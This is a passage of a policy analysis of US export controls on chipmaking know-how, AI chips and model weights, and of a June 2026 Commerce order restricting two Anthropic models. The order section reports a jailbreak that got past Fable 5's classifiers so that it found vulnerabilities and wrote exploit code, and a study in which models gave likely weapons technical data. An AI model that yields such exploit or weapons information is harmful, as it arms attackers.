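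This difference allows another comparison within a single plant. If engineers matter a great deal, machines from Lam or KLA should have broken down more often after October 2022 than those from ASML or Tokyo Electron. American machines also lost their supply of spare parts, so the comparison would have to be limited to faults that take skill rather than parts to fix, such as a chamber that drifts out of adjustment. SMIC must have records of such faults, but it has no reason to publish them.

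The two losses should also have different effects over time. When a plant loses experienced staff, its yields are likely to drop quickly and then recover as others learn the work. A plant that can't buy a particular machine remains limited until someone supplies it. SMIC's known difficulties in 2026 (repeated exposures, limited capacity and a process still in the 7-nanometre class) look more like the effects of a machine shortage. The signs of missing know-how are clearer at the toolmakers. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback between Chinese toolmakers and chip plants as the main barrier to qualifying their equipment for advanced production.

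### Whether the rule slowed China or sped up replacement

SMIC's position is the best evidence that the controls as a whole slowed China. Leading foreign chipmakers were moving towards 2-nanometre chips while SMIC was still refining its 7-nanometre process. McGuire estimated in 2025 that the best American AI chips were five times better than the best Chinese one and that American companies made far more of them. Even the people who described the Shenzhen project to Reuters, who had no obvious reason to credit American policy, said that export restrictions had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

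The staff rule could have added to this delay by removing help when Chinese plants most needed it. They had just lost their American suppliers and had to fit unfamiliar tools into production lines that Americans had helped set up, just as the engineers who knew the reason for each setting were leaving. Even a delay of a year or two could be valuable to the United States while AI is advancing quickly. But the 2019 ban on EUV machines explains SMIC's position at least as well, and it would have applied even if every American had stayed.

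The opposing case is that the controls pushed Chinese chip plants towards local equipment. Before the controls, a plant had little reason to risk expensive wafers on a Chinese etcher when it could buy a better American one. Once American machines came without engineers or reliable supplies of parts, the Chinese etcher became the safer choice, and its maker could learn from the plant's complaints. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls' principal effect has been to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment. AMEC's growth and the rising domestic share fit this account.

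China was already trying to replace foreign equipment, though. It launched Made in China 2025 a decade ago, and the Shenzhen project belongs to an effort that began around 2019. Replacement is also less complete than it looks from the sales figures. McGuire judged in 2025 that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. Tom's Hardware reported that in May 2026 Yin and the founder of SMIC appeared together on state television to ask Chinese plants to give local tools more time on their production lines, so the controls had probably not made the plants eager to do it.

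The controls may well have both reduced Chinese plants' output in the first years and given them better local suppliers later. The rule on American staff probably contributed less to either effect than the restrictions on equipment did. Only ASML made EUV machines, but Chinese plants could replace American staff by training local engineers or bringing in Dutch and Japanese ones, and AMEC did not have to replace Yin at all.

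## Attempts to bring AI know-how under control, 2018 to 2026

BIS restricted some of the work that Americans do at advanced Chinese chip plants, but it has never adopted a comparable rule for people who know how to train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. In 2018 Congress told officials to look for new technologies that needed controls, and AI was an obvious candidate. Over the next eight years they controlled one kind of image-analysis software, AI chips and, on paper, the weights of finished models, but left the skill of training a model almost entirely free of licensing.

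### The 2018 search for emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required several departments to run a continuing joint search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security and that existing controls missed. Officials had to consider whether other countries were developing a technology, how a control would affect work on it in the United States, and whether the control would stop it from spreading. The Commerce Department had to control any technology that qualified, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo.

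In November 2018 BIS asked the public to help identify emerging technologies. Its request listed 14 broad fields, including AI, for which it gave 11 examples, such as neural networks, computer vision, speech processing and AI chips. BIS added that it did not want to extend the EAR to fundamental research.

The examples were names of research fields, which are too broad for a control list. BIS could later define an advanced memory chip by counting its layers, but nobody had a similar measure of skill in training neural networks. Researchers had also published much of what they could write down about training, which put it outside the EAR.

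The search produced very little for AI. In January 2020 BIS began to require a licence to export one kind of software to any country except Canada. The software trained neural networks to find objects in satellite images and similar data. BIS put it in a temporary category for emerging technologies. According to the eCFR's *Regional stability*, an entry in that category expires after a year unless BIS reclassifies the item or extends the entry. BIS can normally extend it only twice, and only if the United States has proposed the same control to its international partners. The entry covered only the software, so an engineer who knew how to build such a program could still explain the method to a foreign colleague.

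### Chip rules that spared foreign staff

In October 2022 officials tried to slow China's progress in AI by controlling hardware. The new licence requirements covered AI chips and the technology for developing and producing them. Without an exemption, an American chip company would have needed a licence before showing an unpublished design to a Chinese engineer in its California office.

BIS avoided this by excluding deemed exports, an exemption that the inspector general later examined. One sentence in the eCFR's June 2026 text of the regulation removes deemed exports from the licence requirements for advanced AI chips, certain chipmaking equipment and the related technology. The Chinese engineer may therefore study a processor that his employer cannot sell to China without a licence. If he moves back to China, he will still remember the design, and officials would have little chance of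 finding out what he told a new employer.

BIS reconsidered the exclusion in October 2023, when it asked for comments on deemed exports as part of a larger revision of the chip rules (Baker McKenzie, 2023), but it kept the exclusion.

BIS was stricter in September 2024, when it introduced controls on several semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items, including technology for making gate-all-around transistors. These transistors succeed the fin-shaped ones in earlier advanced chips, and their gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side.

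BIS again tried not to disrupt existing teams. Companies could keep sharing most of the technology, including later versions, with foreign employees and contractors who already worked for them on 6 September 2024. They could also share much of it with foreign staff hired after that date, except people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency was in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China.

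Neither exclusion covered Chinese staff who worked on gate-all-around technology. BIS dealt with them through a general licence, a standing permission that required companies to file annual reports. Officials could at least learn from these reports which companies were sharing the technology with Chinese nationals, though a company can hardly report how much someone understood of a process it gave them access to.

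The September 2024 rule also contained a full exclusion for technology related to certain advanced plasma etchers. The control on that technology therefore did not require a toolmaker to apply for a licence before teaching a newly hired Chinese engineer how to design such an etcher.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). This memory is made of stacked chips and supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor from sitting idle. A company now needed a licence to send the memory, or the technology for making it, to China. BIS again excluded deemed exports.

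BIS gave its fullest exclusions to the technology closest to AI, so the chip rules did little to slow the movement of knowledge through people, which had worried officials since the Bucy report.

### The control on model weights

Five days before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS published the first American export control on AI models themselves. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send certain model weights to any country. It placed the weights in a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, where the E meant that BIS regarded them as technology.

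BIS chose weights because it thought the other parts of a model were harder to protect. Developers had often published their basic designs and supporting code, and a rival could reverse-engineer the rest more easily than it could train new weights. BIS concluded that it could regulate the spread of advanced AI by controlling the weights and the large clusters of chips needed to produce them.

Skilled staff hardly appear in this explanation. BIS described training as algorithms adjusting the weights until the outputs improve, which is accurate but leaves out the people who decide what to do when the outputs stop improving. Controlling chips and weights makes more sense if those people's judgement is common, because a rival that lacked scarce judgement would struggle even with enough chips.

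Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that the entry covered models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months.

A count of operations is easy to check, but it measures the effort put into training a model rather than the model's ability. A better training method can reach the same performance with fewer operations, so the most skilful developers could have produced a powerful model and stayed below the threshold. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive's copy and summary of the rule, describes the threshold as adjustable. BIS could have lowered it as methods improved, but a lower threshold would have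 caught less capable models trained by less efficient teams.

The exemption for published weights followed from the EAR's general treatment of published information. As a result, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in India, but not to post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese armed forces, could download them.

BIS also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or 18 allies and partners. Under the EAR, a permanent employee is broadly someone hired for at least a year, and some long-term contractors who work full-time under the company's direction also qualify. The exemption did not depend on nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American AI company could have handled the weights of its best model without a licence, but the company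 might have needed one to give a Chinese intern access.

Two other provisions came closer to regulating training. The first applied to some weights produced abroad. If a company in Brazil trained a model past the threshold in a data centre full of chips subject to the EAR, the AGORA text would have brought the weights under the EAR too, even if someone later trained them further.

The second was a warning to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. If one of them helped most kinds of foreign-owned customer train a model above the threshold, BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would illegally send the weights abroad. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans, because it might otherwise be helping to break the law. But BIS was concerned about where the weights would go. 4E091 did not cover knowledge of how to train the model, so an engineer would not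 have needed a licence under it to teach the customer's staff.

### How the control ended

Companies were supposed to begin complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to replace them.

The press release did not repeal the regulation, however, and BIS did not publish a replacement for another 18 months. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

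Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned whether the department could abandon the rule by press release. In November 2025 she asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to decide whether the press release itself counted as a rule, Pillsbury reported. If it did, the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect, and Congress could have used a special procedure to overturn it.

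In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treated the department's promise to repeal the rule separately from its refusal to enforce it. Congress had no repeal to review, because it had not happened yet. The department had argued that its non-enforcement policy merely told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO found that the policy was itself a rule, because it was final, applied to everyone and changed companies' obligations in practice.

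The decision did not revive the weights control. The department had never submitted the press release to Congress, and Pillsbury found no indication of whether it would. The regulation still required a licence, so a company that sent 4E091 weights abroad during this period was relying on the department's promise.

BIS finally repealed the rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091, and Holland & Knight note that it also removed the provision on weights produced abroad. BIS had never enforced the entry or the provision.

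### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

On the day the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the weights control, it published a statement about helping Chinese organisations to train AI. In the statement, BIS (2025) listed three activities that might need a licence. Two involved supplying advanced chips or changing their use. The third was work by US persons, including "any contract, service, or employment", and BIS did not limit it to people who supply chips.

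Someone who read only the description of the third activity could conclude that Americans now needed a licence to work for any Chinese AI company. But an introductory sentence limits all three. A US person needs a licence only if they have knowledge of both of the following:

- Their work will be used for, or may assist, training an AI model for or on behalf of a party based in Macau or a D:5 country.
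- The model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, or by a military-intelligence organisation.

An American engineer who joins a company in Beijing to train a general-purpose chatbot meets the first condition as soon as she starts work, but she does not meet the second merely because the company is Chinese. If the company assigns her to a model that will sort intercepted messages for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, she meets both conditions and needs a licence to continue.

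Her position is less certain if the company trains one model for all its customers and she learns that the bureau is one of them. On a literal reading, she now knows that the model will have a military-intelligence user. BIS did not explain whether one such customer among millions is enough to trigger the restriction, or whether she must stop all work on the model.

The second condition also leaves out most of the armed forces. The statement would not require her to have a licence to train a model that plans supply routes for ordinary Chinese army units, because she would be helping the military but not military intelligence. ITAR might still require one. Work on a model for the Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, would fall into the gap that Wyden and his colleagues wanted BIS to close.

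The statement explained how section 744.6 and related rules already applied, so an engineer who trained a model for a missile programme would have needed a licence even before May 2025. Its main effect was probably to make companies ask more questions. BIS added that it might put a foreign organisation on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if nobody had broken the law.

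BIS could have gone much further, as it had with its notice on chip plants, which applied even if Americans knew of no use in weapons. The statement partly supported a similar notice for AI, since it said that access to chips for training had "the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses. Such a notice might have required Americans to get a licence to help train any large Chinese model. It would also have affected everyone in Chinese companies' American research offices, whatever their nationality, because anyone in the United States is a US person.

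### Classifying five things a researcher might pass on

The table shows how export controls would probably apply in December 2026 if a researcher at an American AI company shared each of five things with either a Chinese colleague on a work visa in San Francisco or an AI developer in Beijing. In this example, neither recipient is on a restricted list, and the researcher knows of no link to weapons or military intelligence.

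| What she shares | How the EAR treat it | Licence for the colleague? | Licence for the Beijing developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published training method | Outside the EAR | No | No |
| An unpublished training recipe | Technology, probably EAR99 | No | No |
| Debugging advice | Technology if it reveals unpublished information; otherwise a service | No | No |
| Unpublished model weights | Probably EAR99 since the repeal of 4E091 | No | No |
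| Design data for an advanced AI chip | Technology under entry 3E001 | No, because of the deemed-export exclusion | Yes |

If a published paper explains how to choose the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, she may discuss the paper with anyone. The same applies to code its developer has posted online for everyone to use.

An AI company's unpublished training recipe might specify the mixture of data, the order in which the model sees it, and the learning rate at each stage. This is information for developing software, so it seems to be technology under the EAR, but no entry on the control list describes it. It is therefore probably EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence. As AI companies have become more secretive, more of their training knowledge has come under the EAR, though BIS does not require a licence for most recipients.

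Her employer may still object. The recipe is probably a trade secret, and she could face a lawsuit or prosecution for giving it away without permission. She would also need an export licence to send it to anyone on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer that BIS added in January 2025.

**Debugging advice.** Suppose the Beijing developer's training run becomes unstable and its engineers call her. If she tells them how her company fixed the same problem, she may be passing on its unpublished technology, and the answer is the same as for the recipe. If she instead looks at their graphs and suggests that a batch of data is faulty, she is using her judgement, and it is hard to identify any item she has exported.

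This distinction would matter if the caller were Zhipu. She would need a licence to reveal the recipe but perhaps not to give the diagnosis, because the Entity List restricts items rather than services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes similar reasoning in BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, which held that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not send the user any commodity, software or technology. In November 2026 BIS restricted some of these services by regulating how data centres use American chips. It could not regulate her phone call in the same way, because she does not need a chip to make a diagnosis.

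The US-person rule does apply to services. If she knew the developer was training the model for a military-intelligence agency, she would need a licence for the diagnosis too, even if it were only one sentence.

Until November 2026 she would have needed a licence to send model weights covered by 4E091 to the Beijing developer. Her Chinese colleague could have used them without one if he was a permanent employee. Now the ordinary rules for unlisted technology probably apply, so she would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or for a forbidden end use. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, it did so in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreign persons access to two models.

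**Chip-design data** is the only one of the five with its own entry on the control list. The rules can apply even to designs that Americans did not create. If a Chinese company uses American software to design an advanced AI chip, it may need a BIS licence to send the production data from China to manufacturers in some other countries.

The researcher needs a licence to send her company's design to Beijing. Under the exclusion as it stood in June 2026, she can show it to her Chinese colleague in San Francisco without one, unless an older control or the one on gate-all-around technology also applies. If he visits China, she needs a licence to discuss the design with him by video call while he is there.

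## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models

In early June 2026, a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American AI company generally did not need an export licence to work with the models his employer trained. On 12 June the Commerce Department made an exception to this for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

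Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The finding reached senior officials, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

### Eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed notice, so BIS did not have to publish it. It mainly required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why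 the restriction was necessary.

The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, and it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Executives had less than 90 minutes to act, according to a New York Times report that NDTV relayed. Some employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies gaining access, while others later heard about a security flaw.

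Anthropic's business customers had a similar problem. A law firm's note in the National Law Review warned them that a foreign employee might reach Fable 5 indirectly, through a coding tool or sales system that sent requests to it automatically. The customers would have had to find those connections even if Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter that Sunday asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the number of signatories later passed 150. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday.

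On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

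Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions in the second half of July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic was consulting the government about who else should have access, although no licence requirement remained.

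Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

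Lutnick gave no reasons, so the fullest early account of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic did not mention a refusal in its 30 June account.

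Another official described a somewhat different purpose to Axios, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). He said the models should stay offline until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That would be a reason to delay a powerful hacking tool even if its safeguards worked.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

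Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

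If those tests are right, the order denied foreign users very little that they could not get elsewhere, at least through this jailbreak. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It reports that CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong, which would be hard to reconcile with the order, but CAISI's own assessment does not seem to be public. Officials may also have worried less about these particular vulnerabilities than about what the next jailbreak would reveal. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a way to unlock them broadly.

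### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in an article on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The same part of the Act led to the search for emerging technologies, which had produced little for AI. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries.

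Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the first ground within a week. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His answer may hold for section 744.22, but it does not address the separate procedure in section 4817. The department could argue that an interim control would be useless if officials had to complete the whole process first.

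The difficulty with section 744.22 is that it concerns military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreign persons from every country. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". BIS had previously required licences for all or nearly all countries, for image-analysis software in 2020 and model weights in 2025, but it had done so through published rules.

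The government's best defence of the order is probably the risk of diversion. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Canada, and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were. That risk is a better argument for checking customers than for barring a French engineer in Anthropic's office from using the models.

### Whether using a model is an export

Even if those provisions allowed a worldwide control, they covered only exports and transfers, and the models' weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control. Customers sent questions over the internet and received answers. BIS had considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

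- In 2009 it said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of technology that a customer creates with it.
- In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it said that letting customers use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

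The 2014 opinion is the closest to Anthropic's case, but BIS wrote all three opinions about particular facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules for online services. BIS could argue that a model able to write attack code differs from ordinary business software. But software companies had relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website after it wrote to Anthropic.

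The deemed-export rule raises the same problem inside the United States, because it applies only to releases of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who uses Fable 5 receives neither, since the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

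The government could reply that a user can extract much of what makes a model valuable through distillation, which involves sending the model enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay argues, however, that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make ordinary use one. The comparison seems fair for a customer who asks a few questions a day, but weaker for one who sends millions to copy the model.

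Congress had also acted as though BIS lacked the power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses for foreign persons' remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips, but its wording could cover other technology.

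These objections apply less to staff than to customers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for restricting a foreign engineer who handled Anthropic's weights than for restricting a foreign customer who asked Fable 5 to fix a website.

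BIS could have avoided some of this dispute by using the US-person rule, which covers services. Anthropic is a US person, and answering questions for a foreign military-intelligence agency is a service even if nothing is exported. Officials could have told Anthropic that supplying the models to certain users "could involve" such support. But the rule would have required a link to a listed end use, and it would have been a strange way to keep Anthropic's own engineers from using its models.

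### The suit by Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It argued that the order exceeded the department's authority and asked the court to set the order aside.

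Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions. This was probably one of its weaker arguments, because the protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick used. Its better argument was that remote use is not an export. Legion would still have faced the limits on judicial review that protect BIS's chip-plant notice. It might therefore have done best to concentrate on the specific step in section 4817's procedure that officials had skipped.

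No court ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion, which the firm represented, dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, complained that other companies building on American AI still faced the same threat. Kessler made a similar point from the government's side, telling Congress that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

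### Using a model and knowing how to build one

A customer who uses Fable 5 to write software learns almost nothing about how Anthropic trained it, but an engineer who helped train it knows a great deal, even if she never uses it again. The June order controlled access to the two models. As far as its published wording shows, it did not stop an American at Anthropic from explaining to a Chinese colleague how the company had chosen its data or rescued a failing training run, or stop that colleague from resigning and taking what he knew to a developer in Beijing.

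The order did interrupt the work through which engineers gain such knowledge. They learn whether a change in training worked partly by testing the finished model, and for two weeks Anthropic's foreign staff could not legally test either of its newest models without a licence. Two weeks probably made little difference to anyone's skill. A permanent order would have mattered much more, because foreign staff would have fallen behind with each new model. It might also have made the models less safe. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could exclude researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

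Even without distillation, customers can sometimes learn about building models. They can show a good enough model the graphs from a training run and get suggestions about what went wrong, which is roughly the help the American researcher gave by telephone in the earlier example. As models get better at this, a developer without experienced staff may be able to get some of the judgement such staff would provide by paying for access to a model. The order would have prevented this with these two models, but the developer could still have used Anthropic's other models or a Chinese one.

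### The idea of barring foreign staff

The order alarmed other AI companies because it covered Anthropic's employees and the government had apparently already considered a broader restriction. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, The Information reported that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models. Industry opposition reportedly kept the idea out of President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which instead asked companies to share new models with the government voluntarily before release. It is unclear how far the proposal got.

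OpenAI seems to have been among the opponents. The State of AI, summarising The Information, says OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that American leadership depended on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said OpenAI was still trying to work out what the action against Anthropic meant for everyone else.

If the government applied the same restriction to every laboratory, companies could still apply for licences or use only American staff, so Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* exaggerated when it speculated on the first day that developing frontier models might become illegal. But a laboratory that had to exclude foreign persons would lose many of the people who knew how its systems worked, because most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad.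 Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other companies' comparable models.

The administration had also taken a milder approach a week before the letter to Anthropic, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set out policy on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The help offered included threat intelligence, joint security exercises and personnel vetting. Vetting would let a laboratory judge foreign employees individually, which the June order did not allow.

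### When a model's answers are controlled technology

A laboratory may have export-control duties towards its foreign staff even if nobody restricts the model. Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled. The EAR and ITAR define technology and technical data by what the information is for, so a detailed design for a missile guidance system would be controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

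The Law Reform Institute tested the idea with help from an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under ITAR. The team asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapon, without any jailbreak. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

This was a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers to check them, and the institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get round the controls. The results show that the legal problem exists, but not how often it comes up or how useful the answers would be to a weapons programme.

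Published information is outside the EAR, but Khawam and Schnabel argue that a developer cannot claim this exemption for every answer just because its model learned from public sources. The model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published. An answer to one user is also not a publication, because the public cannot see it. Answers that closely copy published material probably remain exempt.

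They also argue that the company running the model is the exporter, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. It could owe civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering. But in 2009 BIS told cloud providers that they were not the exporters of what customers made with the providers' computers. BIS might not apply that opinion to an AI company, which does more than rent out computers, since its model does most of the work of producing an answer. Until BIS decides, a company cannot be sure whether it is responsible for such exports.

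If the company is responsible, full compliance looks impossible. A specialist may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the answer depends on the reader's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Blocking every question that might touch a controlled subject would make the model much less useful for ordinary engineering and research. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want the government to focus on the most dangerous subjects and consider what foreign models can already provide.

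### Control plans and vetting inside a laboratory

The problem is easier to manage with employees than with the public, because a company knows who its employees are. But it is more serious in one respect, since staff may use unreleased models that are more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards.

Suppose a Chinese chemist on a work visa tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a nerve agent. He receives nothing if the model refuses, but if it gives him detailed, unpublished production steps, the company may have made a deemed export to China before anyone could classify the answer.

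*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that laboratories adapt the technology control plans that chipmakers and defence firms already use. In such a plan, BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An ordinary plan records who opens which files, so it would miss the chemist, who opened none. The article therefore proposes that laboratories log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses.

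A log discourages misuse and helps the company report a violation, but it cannot undo one. It would also contain any controlled information the models had produced, so the company would have to limit who could read it. Choosing an employee who is not a foreign person would be safer for the nerve-agent test.

The article also proposes stricter vetting for employees with more sensitive access. The table compares the article's suggestions with what the EAR would probably require for a Chinese employee in December 2026.

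| What the employee can reach | Proposed vetting | What probably needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company systems | Immigration status and restricted-party lists | Usually nothing |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | Review of contacts with countries of concern | Controlled information in a model's answers |
| Raw weights, or the power to disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, fuller investigation and continuing checks | Nothing for the weights themselves, unless BIS sends a letter |

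The bottom row shows how far security and export law have diverged. Weights are what a foreign government would most like to steal, yet a laboratory would vet the employee who handles them to prevent theft rather than to comply with the EAR.

The review of contacts in the middle row follows an ITAR provision. Reviewers consider regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business ties and other signs that someone might pass on technology. This is close to what the Augustine committee recommended in 2007, and it is fairer than a test of birthplace alone. But a Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year would meet the criteria for both regular travel and continuing contact. The outcome would depend largely on whether the reviewer saw those visits as normal family life or as a warning sign.

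### Licences and California law

If a Chinese employee's work involves controlled technology, the laboratory needs a licence even if it has vetted them. Each application covers one person, and the laboratory must keep that person away from the controlled work while BIS decides. BIS's average processing time in 2025 was more than three times the length of the June episode, so a researcher could miss much of a new model's testing while waiting.

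ITAR is stricter because the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory often cannot predict whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or ITAR. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* therefore suggests keeping Chinese employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use models for other work. This would affect far fewer people than the June order did, although some of those excluded might be a laboratory's best specialists in chemical or biological safety.

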